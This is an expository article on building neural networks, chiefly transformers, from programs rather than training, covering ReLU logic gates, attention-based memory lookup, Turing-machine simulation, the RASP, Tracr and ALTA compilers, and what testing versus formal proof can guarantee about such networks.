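# Neural networks built from programs, and what can be guaranteed about their behavior

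## Constructed networks and the kinds of guarantee

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights and the network's layout determine which output each input produces. Almost every network in practical use got its weights from an optimizer, usually gradient descent. In gradient descent, a computer runs the network on examples, measures the error of the outputs, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The result is a *trained network*. Nobody chose its individual weights, and usually nobody can say what any one of them is for.

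A *constructed network* gets its weights from a program, a formula or a written design, without fitting to data. The constructor may be a person, a *compiler* or, more recently, a language model. A compiler here is software that turns a program in a formal language into the weights of a network that computes it. A computer can run the original program directly, and Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) concede in *Spec2Weights* that the program is simpler for a stand-alone rule. They see a use for constructed networks where a network is required anyway: on a fixed accelerator chip, as a test bed with a known answer, or inside a model that mixes learned and exact parts. Mixed models raise the question of whether the exact parts can give any assurance about the whole model.

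Papailiopoulos maintains a public leaderboard for the smallest transformers (the architecture behind language models), both trained and hand-coded, that can add two ten-digit numbers. In April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters (separate weights) and the smallest hand-coded one had 10. Such a gap is expected because an optimizer may not be able to find a network that can be written by hand. In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, the builder of a hand-coded adder with 36 parameters doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn that design, partly because its huge output scores would make training unstable.

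People have designed neural networks to meet specifications since the artificial neuron was introduced. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled neurons as all-or-none units with thresholds, and one of the two problems they posed was "to find a net which will behave in a specified way". They gave a procedure for conditions that reach back only a limited time, and used it to build a small net that reproduces the illusion that a brief cold touch feels warm. They also remarked that a net with a tape attached can compute exactly what a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can compute. Siegelmann (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, written with Eduardo Sontag, proved that finite recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, can simulate every Turing machine, and that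 about 1,000 units suffice for a universal one. RASP, a programming language for transformers, appeared in 2021, and Tracr, a compiler for it, in 2023. The large constructions date from 2026. In March, Percepta's company blog, *Field Notes*, described a computer inside a transformer that executes C programs for millions of steps. By November, *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) listed a processor, a parallel processor and a file system among the things that people had compiled into Qwen language models. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added arithmetic circuits to pretrained models from IBM and Alibaba. Also in November, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch, and that these outplay networks trained for 100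 million steps.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. For the ten-digit adder, they can be the digits and the signs + and =. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of numbers, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors then pass through the layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms into transformer weights, defines a layer as attention followed by a feed-forward network, each of which adds its output to the existing vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of this running vector as a *residual stream* that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. People who construct networks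 treat the stream as a row of labelled slots. In the 36-parameter adder, one slot holds the value of the digit and others flag the special signs.

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. Three matrices turn the vector at each position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between a query and a key gives a score, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position $i$ receives the weighted average of the values:

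$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In a language model the sums run only over positions up to $i$, so the output at position $i$ doesn't depend on later tokens. If one score is much larger than the rest, nearly all the weight falls on a single position, and attention essentially copies the value there. Designs that need exact lookup rely on this *hard attention*, which softmax only approximates. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, multiplies the scores by 9,999 to get close. Designs that need a sum have to account for attention computing an average instead. The 36-parameter adder scales each digit by its power of ten and averages the results. It then compares that average with the candidate answers,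 which it has scaled down by the same factor that averaging scales down the sum.

The feed-forward network treats each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$ replaces negative numbers by zero. Two hidden units are enough to add two numbers:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y) = x+y$$

When the sum is positive the second term vanishes, and when it is negative the first one does.

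Most transformers also normalize the vector. RMSNorm, the common version, divides it by the root mean square of its entries, which keeps training numerically stable. In a constructed network, this multiplies the number in one slot by a factor that depends on the contents of all the other slots, and Sah allows for that factor to vary more than 250-fold.

After the last layer, an output matrix produces one score for every possible token. The code around the network picks a token (for arithmetic, the one with the highest score), appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, so an adder gives its answer one digit at a time. The choice of a digit is discrete, although everything before it is continuous, so small errors don't change the answer as long as the correct digit still has the highest score. The *margin* is how far a value is from the point where such a decision would change.

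### Tested, checked and proved

Suppose somebody offers a network that adds two numbers and says that it is correct. This can mean quite different things.

It may mean that the network was *tested* and behaved as specified on a sample of inputs. Papailiopoulos's checking script runs each entry on 10,000 random pairs, out of $10^{20}$ possible pairs, plus 10 edge cases, and requires 99% accuracy. If all 10,000 random pairs come out right, one can say with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than about 3 pairs in 10,000, which still allows up to about $3 \times 10^{16}$ wrong sums. The errors may also be concentrated in one kind of input. A carry that starts in the last column and runs through all ten occurs in roughly one random pair in two billion, so a network that mishandles only those carries would almost always pass a purely random test. This is why the script adds edge cases,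 which include the longest carry chains. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), which studies trained transformers that convert into readable Python code, makes the general point that even a perfect score on a sampled test set does not guarantee correctness.

*Exhaustively checked* means that somebody ran the network on every input of a finite domain. An adder for two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 input pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked a network that acts as an 8-bit arithmetic-logic unit, the part of a processor that does sums and logical operations. With five operations it has 327,680 inputs, and the check took 4.5 seconds. At that pace the ten-digit adder would need more than forty million years. An exhaustive check is a proof for every input in the domain, but only about the computation that ran. Another machine may add the same terms in a different order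 and round differently, so the result carries over only with a further argument that rounding never occurs, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues supply.

A network is *proved over the real numbers* when a mathematical argument shows that it would meet its specification if arithmetic were exact. The two-unit adder meets this standard because one line of algebra covers every pair of real numbers, which testing could not do. Yang and colleagues mark addition, the maximum of two numbers and every Boolean function as exact in a feed-forward layer, but a comparison such as "is $x$ greater than zero?" only as approximate, because the layer's output varies continuously with $x$ while the correct answer changes abruptly at zero.

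*Proved for machine arithmetic* is a stronger claim. It means that the network meets its specification even with the rounding of the number format and code actually used. Float32, the usual 32-bit format, can represent every whole number exactly only up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. The two-unit adder therefore outputs 16,777,216 when given 16,777,216 and 1, although its algebra is correct. The 36-parameter adder runs in 64-bit arithmetic for this reason, since it holds the whole eleven-digit total in a single number. The same weights can be proved correct in one format but not in another. Sah's circuits get their carries right if a certain error stays below 0.5. For values up to 81, Sah proves that it stays below 0.15 in float32 and below 0.31 in TF32, a reduced-precision format of graphics processors. In the 16-bit format BF16, the worst-case bound reaches 1.43, so Sah observed correct carries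 but could not prove them.

Last, a *system-level guarantee* is a proved statement about the whole deployed system, including its learned parts and surroundings. If the adder is part of a language model that helps with invoices, the total the user sees is right only if the learned part switches the adder on at the right moment and the right two numbers reach it. No theorem about the adder alone can prove that this happens. Sah's evidence at this level comes from a test in which the circuits never switched on in 11,134 trials on text outside the intended domain. This is a good result, but like 10,000 correct random sums, it is test evidence and not a proof.

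These definitions don't depend on where the weights came from. One can check a trained 8-bit adder exhaustively just as well as a constructed one. Construction provides a starting point for a proof, because the designer knows what each weight is for. A trained network for the same task may have its neurons permuted, rescaled and entangled, as Bates points out. Bates describes the constructed networks as correct by construction, which is fair as long as one remembers that a design can also contain mistakes.

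### From intention to deployment

An argument that a deployed system will do what somebody wants depends on a chain of links: the intended behavior, the specification, the program, the weights, the arithmetic that runs, and the system around the network. If any link breaks, the system may still behave well, but the argument no longer proves that it will.

A proof shows that a network meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the network must do. One specification is that for all whole numbers $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 9,999,999,999, the output tokens spell out $x+y$. No proof can show that this is what the user had in mind. Some of the user's invoices may be refunds, with negative amounts that the specification leaves out. An ordinary program might stop with an error message at such an input, but a network always produces some output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certify a network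 that gives the day of the week for every date from 1600 to 2399, but for an impossible date it returns some weekday without warning. Their remedy is to validate the date first with a simple check in the calling code.

The same network also had an error at a later step, where the program did not match the specification. A language model wrote the Python program that sets the network's weights and, working from memory, set one constant to 4 instead of 5, so every date came out one day off. A proof that the weights match the program would still have succeeded, because they did match. Only a comparison with the calendar itself exposes this kind of error.

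A compiler turns the program into weights, and a general theorem about the compiler can cover every program it compiles. *The Neural Compiler* (2026) gives such a theorem for a small language of numerical programs. The compiled network performs the same floating-point operations as the program and returns the same result for every input in a "safe domain", where no intermediate step divides by zero, takes the square root of a negative number, or takes the logarithm of zero or a negative number. The theorem also covers incorrect programs, so the compiled network reproduces their errors.

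A guarantee about a constructed network can fail when the network runs on real hardware. Siegelmann and Sontag's network stores an entire stack of symbols in one rational number, so its memory is unlimited in theory. Bates implemented a version in 64-bit arithmetic in which each removal of a symbol from the stack multiplies the rounding error by 40. The contents are no longer reliable after nine removals, which is enough to check strings of eight brackets. A guarantee can also fail long after it was proved, even if the weights don't change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list common performance settings, such as automatic conversion to 16-bit numbers, under which their certificates no longer hold.

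A network always depends on code outside it. Papailiopoulos's rules forbid a generation loop that pairs up digits or passes carries along, since the Python code would then be solving the problem instead of the model. A guarantee must account for even a generic loop, because the result depends on that loop working correctly. In *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights*, a trained network's calculations are placed inside another model's weights, but a host program still does the routing and decoding. A theorem about those weights doesn't cover the host program, and a bug in the decoding can turn an exact result into a wrong answer.

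## How logic, lookup and memory are built from weights

Most constructed networks do their discrete work on bits. The values 0 and 1 lie far enough apart that a small error doesn't turn one into the other, and single units of a feed-forward layer can compute the basic logical operations exactly. Bates starts from these three:

$$\mathrm{NOT}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

$$\mathrm{AND}(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

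$$\mathrm{NOR}(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$$

NOR gives 1 only if both inputs are 0. Checking every possible input proves that a gate is correct. For AND, the sum $x_1+x_2-1$ is −1, 0, 0 and 1 for the four pairs of bits, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. An AND of $k$ bits subtracts $k-1$ from the sum instead of 1.

OR takes one more layer, because simply adding the inputs would give 2 for a pair of ones. The usual way out is to compute NOR and then negate it. Exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, is beyond any single unit. The weighted sum inside a unit is linear, so its values at (0,1) and (1,0) add up to the same total as its values at (0,0) and (1,1). If the unit outputs 1 for both mixed pairs, that total is 2, and the sum must be positive for at least one of the pairs where the answer should be 0. Bates therefore combines OR with NAND, the negation of AND:

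$$x_1 \oplus x_2=\mathrm{AND}(\mathrm{NAND}(x_1,x_2),\ \mathrm{OR}(x_1,x_2))$$

A gate uses only a few slots of the vector, and the layer must leave the others unchanged. Bates starts each weight matrix as the identity matrix, which copies every slot, and changes only the rows of the slots that the gate writes to. Storing the AND of slots $i$ and $j$ in slot $i$ changes only two numbers: the weight from $j$ to $i$ becomes 1, and the bias of $i$ becomes −1. ReLU doesn't change the copied slots because they hold zeros and ones.

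### Adders and tables

A half adder takes two bits and produces a sum bit, which is their XOR, and a carry bit, which is their AND. In Bates's library it has three layers, each of which overwrites the two input slots. For the inputs 1 and 1, the slots change like this:

| Layer | Slot $i$ | Slot $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | AND = ReLU(1+1−1) = 1 | NOR = ReLU(1−1−1) = 0 |
| 2 | NAND = ReLU(1−1) = 0 | OR = ReLU(1−0) = 1 |
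| 3 | Sum = ReLU(0+1−1) = 0 | Carry = ReLU(1−0) = 1 |

A carry of 1 and a sum of 0 make binary 10, which is 2.

For longer numbers, each column must also add the carry from the column to its right. A full adder does this with two half adders and two more layers that combine their carries with an OR. It is eight layers deep, so a chain of seven full adders for 7-bit numbers has 56 layers. Two ReLU units can do the same sum in one step when each number is stored in a single slot, but separate bits are worth the extra layers because attention can later compare them one by one. Subtraction uses the same circuit. To subtract 1 from a 7-bit number, the library adds 127 (1111111 in binary) and drops the carry out of the top column. For example, 2 + 127 is 128 + 1, and dropping the 128 leaves 1.

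A designer can also write a function out as a table, with one unit to detect each entry. Suppose the input pairs one of six states with one of five symbols. In a *one-hot* code, each option has its own slot, and only the slot of the current option holds a 1. The detector for a given state and symbol computes the AND of their two slots. Exactly one of the 30 detectors outputs 1, and the second layer passes that 1 to the slots that make up the entry's result. The second layer can do this by adding the detectors' outputs, because only one detector is on at a time.

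Yang and colleagues generalize this to any function of $m$ bits. Each of the $2^m$ possible inputs gets a detector with a weight of +1 for every bit that should be 1 and −1 for every bit that should be 0, and the bias is set so that only an exact match gives a positive result. For XOR, this construction reduces to one hidden layer with two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. For larger functions, the number of detectors can grow exponentially with $m$. An adder for two 7-bit numbers has 14 input bits, so it would need up to 16,384 detectors, while the chain of full adders uses a narrow vector and 56 layers.

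Some of their recipes are exact only within a range. A choice between two numbers, "if $p=1$ then $x$, else $y$", takes two units:

$$\mathrm{if}(p,x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+p-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-p)$$

This works as long as $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1. If $p=1$ and $y=3$, for example, the second unit should be off but contributes 2. The test "is $x$ greater than zero?" becomes $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\epsilon))/\epsilon$, which is wrong only for $x$ between 0 and $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=1$ it is exact for all whole numbers, because none of them lies strictly between 0 and 1. A proof about a larger network therefore has to show that each part receives only inputs for which it is exact.

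### Attention as memory lookup

A program also has to read back what it stored earlier. To allow this, the designer puts an address and a value into the vector at each position. The query holds the address to look up, each key holds the address stored at its position, and attention should return the value from the position whose key matches the query.

Wei, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, write addresses in binary with −1 in place of 0. The dot product of two such addresses is the number of bits that agree minus the number that disagree. With $w$ bits, the right address scores $w$ and every other address scores at most $w-2$, because each wrong bit lowers the score by 2.

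When nothing is stored at the address, plain attention would return whatever matches best. Wei and colleagues prevent this with a *null key*, a fixed extra entry with a value of zero and a score of exactly $w-1$, where $w$ is the number of address bits. This score is 1 below a full match and at least 1 above any partial match. With seven-bit addresses, a full match scores 7, the null key 6 and everything else 5 or less.

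All this assumes hard attention. One line of algebra limits how much weight softmax can leave on the wrong positions. Let there be $n$ positions, let the right one have the score $s^*$, and let all others score at least $g$ less. If the designer multiplies the scores by a scale $\kappa$, the total weight on wrong positions is

$$\frac{\sum_{j\ne j^*}e^{\kappa s_j}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa s_j}}\ \le\ \frac{(n-1)\,e^{\kappa(s^*-g)}}{e^{\kappa s^*}}\ =\ (n-1)\,e^{-\kappa g}$$

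The inequality holds because each wrong term in the numerator is at most $e^{\kappa(s^*-g)}$ and the denominator is at least as large as the right term. For 1,000 positions, a gap of 1 and a scale of 20, the bound is $999\,e^{-20}$, or about 2 in a million. If the stored values lie between 0 and 1, the retrieved value is off by at most this much.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of positions but falls exponentially with the scale, so long memories need only slightly larger scales. For sequences of up to $N$ positions, Yang and colleagues set $\kappa=\ln(8N)/g$, which keeps the error in a stored bit below 1/4. With a gap of 1, this scale is about 9 for a thousand positions and 16 for a million. Bates's scale of 9,999 is so much larger that ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds $e^{-9999}$ to zero, and softmax then behaves as hard attention.

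With a moderate scale, small errors remain and can grow from layer to layer. Wei and colleagues remove them with a rounding step made of two ReLU units:

$$\mathrm{round}(z)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac13)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac23)$$

The rounding turns any value below 1/3 into exactly 0 and any value above 2/3 into exactly 1. In their toy example, each layer in a chain multiplies a signal by a weight of 1, and the final answer is right if the signal stays above 0.5. In a chain of 100 layers, lowering every weight by 3% reduces the signal to about 0.05. With rounding after each layer, the signal stays at exactly 1 unless some weight drops by more than a third. Bates lists no such rounding layers among the library's modules and leaves open how much the weights can change before the simulation fails.

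Binary codes are only one way to write an address. Yang and colleagues collect four others, and for 1,000 positions their formulas give quite different costs:

| Address code | Numbers per address | Smallest score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, ±1 (Wei and colleagues) | 10 | 2, or 1 with a null key |
| One-hot | 1,000 | 1 |
| Nearly orthogonal random vectors | about 1,460 | 0.5 |
| Position and its square | 2 | 1 |
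| Layer-norm hash | 4 | about $2\times10^{-12}$ |

The random vectors save space only for much longer sequences, since their length grows with the logarithm of $N$. For a million positions, the same formula gives about 2,800 numbers instead of a million. The code with squares scores position $j$ as $2qj-j^2$ when the query is for position $q$. This equals $q^2-(q-j)^2$, which is largest at $j=q$. This code is very compact, but float32 cannot represent every square exactly after position 4,096.

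A network that counts with attention often produces $x/i$ instead of $x$. The layer-norm hash removes the unknown divisor $i$, because normalizing $(x/i,1/i,-x/i,-1/i)$ gives the same result as normalizing $(x,1,-x,-1)$. However, with this hash, the gap between the highest attention score and the next highest shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Around position 1,000, softmax would need a scale of more than four trillion to meet the same error limit.

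### One step of a simulated Turing machine

A Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned at one cell, and a finite set of states. For each state and symbol, a table gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move the head. Bates's library takes this table and a list of final states, and sets a transformer's weights so that each pass carries out one step of the machine. The library follows the construction by Wei and colleagues, who prove their theorem for hard attention and state that their theory also covers softmax.

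The example machine decides whether brackets are balanced. B and E mark the ends of the tape. In state R the head moves right to the first closing bracket and replaces it with a star. In state M it moves left to the nearest opening bracket and stars that too. When no closing bracket is left, state V checks on the way back that only stars remain, and the machine ends in T (true) or F (false). For the input B()E, with cells numbered from 0, the first seven steps are:

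| Step | State | Cell | Symbol there | Machine writes | Head moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I (start) | 0 | B | B | 1 |
| 2 | R | 1 | ( | ( | 2 |
| 3 | R | 2 | ) | * | 1 |
| 4 | M | 1 | ( | * | 2 |
| 5 | R | 2 | * | * | 3 |
| 6 | R | 3 | E | E | 2 |
| 7 | V | 2 | * | * | 1 |

The transformer's encoder holds the original tape, with one vector per cell, and its decoder keeps a log, with one vector per step. Because the transformer can't overwrite the tape, it finds a cell's current contents by searching the log for the last step that wrote there.

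If the machine can run for up to 100 steps, each vector in the log has 59 numbers. Six hold the state, ten hold two symbols, and 21 hold three 7-bit numbers: the step, the head's current cell and its next cell. The remaining 22 are scratch space.

Step 7 shows why the search is needed. The detector for state V and symbol * outputs 1, and the table's second layer writes the next state (V again), the symbol * and the direction "left". The chain of full adders then computes the new cell, 2 − 1 = 1. The network must now find the symbol in cell 1, which could be the opening bracket from the original tape, the opening bracket written in step 2 or the star written in step 4. The star is correct, and if the machine read an opening bracket in state V instead, it would stop in F and reject a balanced string.

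A first attention layer checks whether any step has written to cell 1. Steps 2 and 4 both match and share the weight equally. Both carry the value 1, so their average is 1. Seven more attention layers find the number of the latest matching step, one bit at a time from the top. At each bit, the query combines the address of cell 1, the bits found so far, and a 1 for the next bit. No step so far has a number of 8 or more, so the null key scores highest for the first four bits, and they are 0. At the fifth bit, which stands for 4, step 4 scores 12, the null key 11 and step 2 10, so this bit is 1. The null key scores highest for the last two bits, so the result is 0000100, or step 4.

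One more attention layer fetches the symbol that step 4 wrote, the star. The decoder also looks up cell 1 in the encoder and gets the original symbol, an opening bracket. A few feed-forward layers then select the last written symbol if there is one, otherwise the original symbol, otherwise a blank. The decoder adds the finished vector, with state V, cell 1 and a star, to the log. Two steps later the machine stops in state T.

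The weights fix the maximum number of steps. This machine takes $2n^2+4n+3$ steps on a string of $n$ nested pairs, so six pairs take 99 steps and seven take 129, one more than seven bits can number. Handling seven pairs therefore requires a slightly larger network. An eighth bit widens the vector from 59 to 63 and adds one full adder and one search layer. A limit of a million steps would need a width of 111. The log adds more to memory and computation than the extra width does, because it grows by one vector per step and every attention layer that reads it has to compare the query with every vector in it.

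### Why binary codes need less precision

An earlier transformer construction, which Wei and colleagues modify, needs more precise numbers the longer the machine runs. Its position codes contain entries that shrink as the number of steps grows. If a code contains $1/t$ for step $t$, for example, the entries for steps 999,999 and 1,000,000 differ by only about $10^{-12}$. Bates points to a second source of small fractions in that construction. When $t$ positions tie for the highest score, hard attention gives each a weight of $1/t$, and the network has to represent the result accurately.

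Twenty binary slots, each holding a 0 or a 1, can number a million steps. However long the run, neighboring steps differ by a full unit in at least one slot, so a longer run needs more slots but not more precise numbers. Ties still occur, as in the check on cell 1, but only between positions with identical values, so averaging them returns that same value. The attention scores also stay small, never exceeding 14 in the bracket example. Wei and colleagues report needing $\log\log T$ bits of precision for $T$ steps, compared with at least $\log T$ in earlier work. For a million steps, that is roughly 4 bits instead of 20, up to constant factors.

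Bates's second network, a recurrent one modeled on Siegelmann and Sontag's, stores a stack as a single number. In its four-layer version, pushing bit $a$ onto a stack with value $v$ gives $(v+2a+1)/4$. Starting from an empty stack at 0, pushing 1 gives 3/4, and pushing 0 on top gives 7/16. A value above 1/2 means that the top bit is 1. Computing $4v-2a-1$ removes the top bit $a$, so taking the 0 off again restores 3/4. This method needs no log or search, but each stored bit takes two binary digits, so twelve bits fill the 24 binary digits of precision in a float32. The transformer's log can grow without any number needing more precision.

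### Other ways to hold the tape

The choice of memory determines how much time and space the simulation needs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity (2026)* uses a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, and treats the sequence itself as the tape. One unit marks the cell where the machine's head is, other units hold the machine's state at that cell, and two attention heads read the neighboring cells. The machine's head moves at most one cell per step and the sequence grows by one token per step, so the tape never runs out. Since each cell holds its current symbol, the network doesn't have to search a log. Bates also lists a design by Li and Wang that keeps both the network's size and its precision constant, but for each simulated step it generates as many tokens as the machine has cells in use. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li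 and Wang, 2026) also addresses the efficiency of simulation.

For a single task, a designer who knows a better algorithm doesn't need the Turing machine. Yang and colleagues describe a bracket checker with only two layers, which represents an opening bracket by +1 and a closing one by −1. The first attention layer averages these values up to position $i$, which gives the count of opening minus closing brackets, divided by $i$. A negative value means that a bracket closed too early, and a ReLU unit turns it into an error signal. The second attention layer averages the errors. The string is balanced if the final count and the final average error are both zero. For ")(", the count ends at zero, but the first bracket leaves an average error of 1/2.

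Over the real numbers, this works for strings of any length in one pass, with no step limit, but its margin is much smaller. In a string of length $n$, the smallest error that should lead to rejection can be about $1/n^2$, or $10^{-8}$ for 10,000 brackets, whereas the simulated machine always distinguishes 0 from 1. The two-layer design can only check brackets. Bates's library accepts any transition table, but a programmer must first write the whole program as a Turing machine.

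## Compilers from programming languages to transformer weights

Simulating a Turing machine step by step wastes much of what a transformer can do, since a transformer processes all positions in parallel. To use this parallelism, a programmer needs a language whose operations match those of attention and feed-forward layers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed one, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP).

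### RASP

A RASP program works on whole sequences at once, starting with `tokens`, the input, and `indices`, the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. An elementwise operation such as `indices + 1` treats each position separately, like a feed-forward layer. Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions and together act like an attention head. `select` compares every pair of positions and produces a square table of true and false values called a *selector*. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of the values it selected, or a copy if it selected only one.

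This program reverses its input:

```
select_all = select(1, 1, ==)
length     = 1 / aggregate(select_all, indicator(indices == 0))
flip       = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse    = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

No position holds the length of the input, so the program has to compute it. Every position averages a sequence that has a 1 in first place and zeros elsewhere. The result is 1 divided by the length. For the input "hey", the network then computes:

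| Part of the network | Result | at h | at e | at y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | index | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention, layer 1 | average of 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | length − index − 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention, layer 2 | token at that index | y | e | h |

The program determines the number of layers. Each `aggregate` becomes an attention head in a later layer than everything it depends on, and each elementwise operation goes into the earliest feed-forward layer where its inputs are ready. Reversal therefore takes two layers with one head each. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of this size on the task, and the best reached 99.99% accuracy. One-layer transformers averaged 23.1%.

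Such a count shows that a certain size is enough, but not that a smaller network would fail. The RASP program for sorting also takes two layers, yet trained networks with one layer averaged 99.0% accuracy, apparently by counting how often each token of the limited alphabet occurs instead.

### From program to weights with Tracr

The original RASP software draws the layers and heads but doesn't produce weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, added this step. Their main example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

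```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For "xacx" the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six passes.

It first traces the program into a graph, with `tokens` and `indices` at one end, the output at the other and a node for each operation in between. It then lists the values that each node can produce. The list is finite because the user must fix the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance, but it may include values that never occur. In the reversal program, for strings of up to five characters, the length lies between 1 and 5 and the index between 0 and 4. Combining every length with every index gives values from −4 to 4 for `length - indices - 1`, although only 0 to 4 ever occur.

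The third pass translates each node separately. A categorical variable gets a one-hot code, and a numerical one gets a single slot. Elementwise operations on categories become lookup tables in a feed-forward layer, much like the table of states and symbols in Bates's Turing machine. The table for an operation with two inputs needs a hidden unit for every pair of values. For numerical variables, the layer divides the input range into buckets and assigns an output value to each.

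Tracr turns a selector into a matrix that gives selected pairs a score of 1 and all others a score of 0. It uses a special token at the beginning of the sequence in place of a null key, and gives that token a score of 1/2. Tracr multiplies all scores by 100 by default, so the special token's score is 50 below that of a selected pair and 50 above that of an unselected one. For 1,000 positions, the bound from the previous section limits the weight on wrong positions to at most $999\,e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-19}$.

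The fourth pass assigns these blocks to layers, based on the longest path from the input to each node. It uses heuristics and doesn't always find the smallest network. In the example, the test for x needs a feed-forward part, and the average needs an attention head after it. Since a transformer always starts with attention and ends with a feed-forward part, the compiled network has two layers, and its first attention part and last feed-forward part do nothing.

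The fifth pass gives each variable its own slots in the residual stream, and no other variable may use them anywhere in the network. The example needs 14 slots, 12 for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Until this point, Tracr works with matrices whose rows and columns have names. The last pass merges parallel blocks, splits each score matrix into query and key weights, and writes out the numerical weights.

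The result runs on a standard transformer without the normalization that most pretrained models have. Some RASP programs also need rewriting because they combine selectors with "and" or "or", which attention cannot do in general. Adding two score matrices gives 2 to pairs that satisfy both conditions, 1 to pairs that satisfy one, and 0 to the rest. This works for "and" when the special token has a score of 3/2. For "or", pairs with scores of 1 and 2 should get equal weight, but after the scores are scaled by 100, softmax gives almost all the weight to pairs that scored 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no other matrix over the same separate variables solves the problem. The programmer can instead create a variable for each combination of values, but two variables with ten values each then take up 100 slots.

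With a few such changes, they compiled programs for every task in the RASP paper. However, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated random RASP programs and found that Tracr stops with an error on some valid ones. Tracr also mistranslates certain averages over several positions, so it includes a validator that flags them. Combining several pairs of variables in one program could increase compile time from less than a second to several minutes.

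### What one pass cannot compute

RASP has no loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The number of arithmetic operations in one pass over $n$ tokens grows roughly as $n^2$, so no choice of weights can solve a problem that requires $n^3$ operations on long inputs. Lindner and colleagues cite a tighter limit by Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) for transformers whose attention spreads evenly over the best matches, as in RASP. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can simulate these transformers, using simple gates that each test whether enough of their inputs are 1. Complexity theorists generally expect that such circuits can't carry out arbitrarily long chains of dependent steps.

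The kind of attention also affects what a transformer can recognize. Weiss and colleagues cite Hahn's 2020 proof that transformers with hard attention can't recognize balanced strings with two kinds of brackets, which means accepting "([])" and rejecting "([)]". They also give a RASP program that recognizes balanced strings with any number of kinds, using four layers with at most two heads each. Both results hold because RASP can average over many positions and use the average to count, while hard attention copies from only one position.

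As in the two-layer bracket checker, the margin shrinks as the string gets longer. To count $w$ selected positions, Tracr's attention head computes $1/(1+w)$, and the next feed-forward layer recovers $w$. If the network stores these fractions in BF16, some neighboring counts round to the same fraction from about 180 on.

A program with more steps requires either more layers or more passes through the network. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses more passes. Its language, RASP-L, is a restricted version of RASP in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, and the output at the last position is the next token. The network can carry out a loop by writing intermediate results into its output.

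### Loops and rules

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) uses more layers. Its compiler gives every layer the same weights, so the layer acts as the body of a loop. A program in its language, also called ALTA, lists the variables stored at each position, the attention heads, and one function that updates the variables. If the program also includes a halting condition, it compiles to a Universal Transformer, which repeats its layer until the condition holds.

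One of their programs computes parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own bit, and only the first position is marked as done. In every round, each position that is not done reads its left neighbor. If the neighbor is done, the position replaces its own bit with the XOR of the two bits and is marked as done. For 1, 0, 1, the second position becomes 1 in the first round and the third becomes 0 in the second, so the number of ones is even. A string of $n$ bits takes $n-1$ rounds. If attention finds the left neighbor by relative position, the same finite set of weights works for every length.

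Another of their programs for parity needs only one layer. It uses an attention head to count the ones, then looks up in a table whether the count is even. The table needs an entry for every possible count, so the program handles only strings with at most a fixed number of ones. The number of layers needed therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

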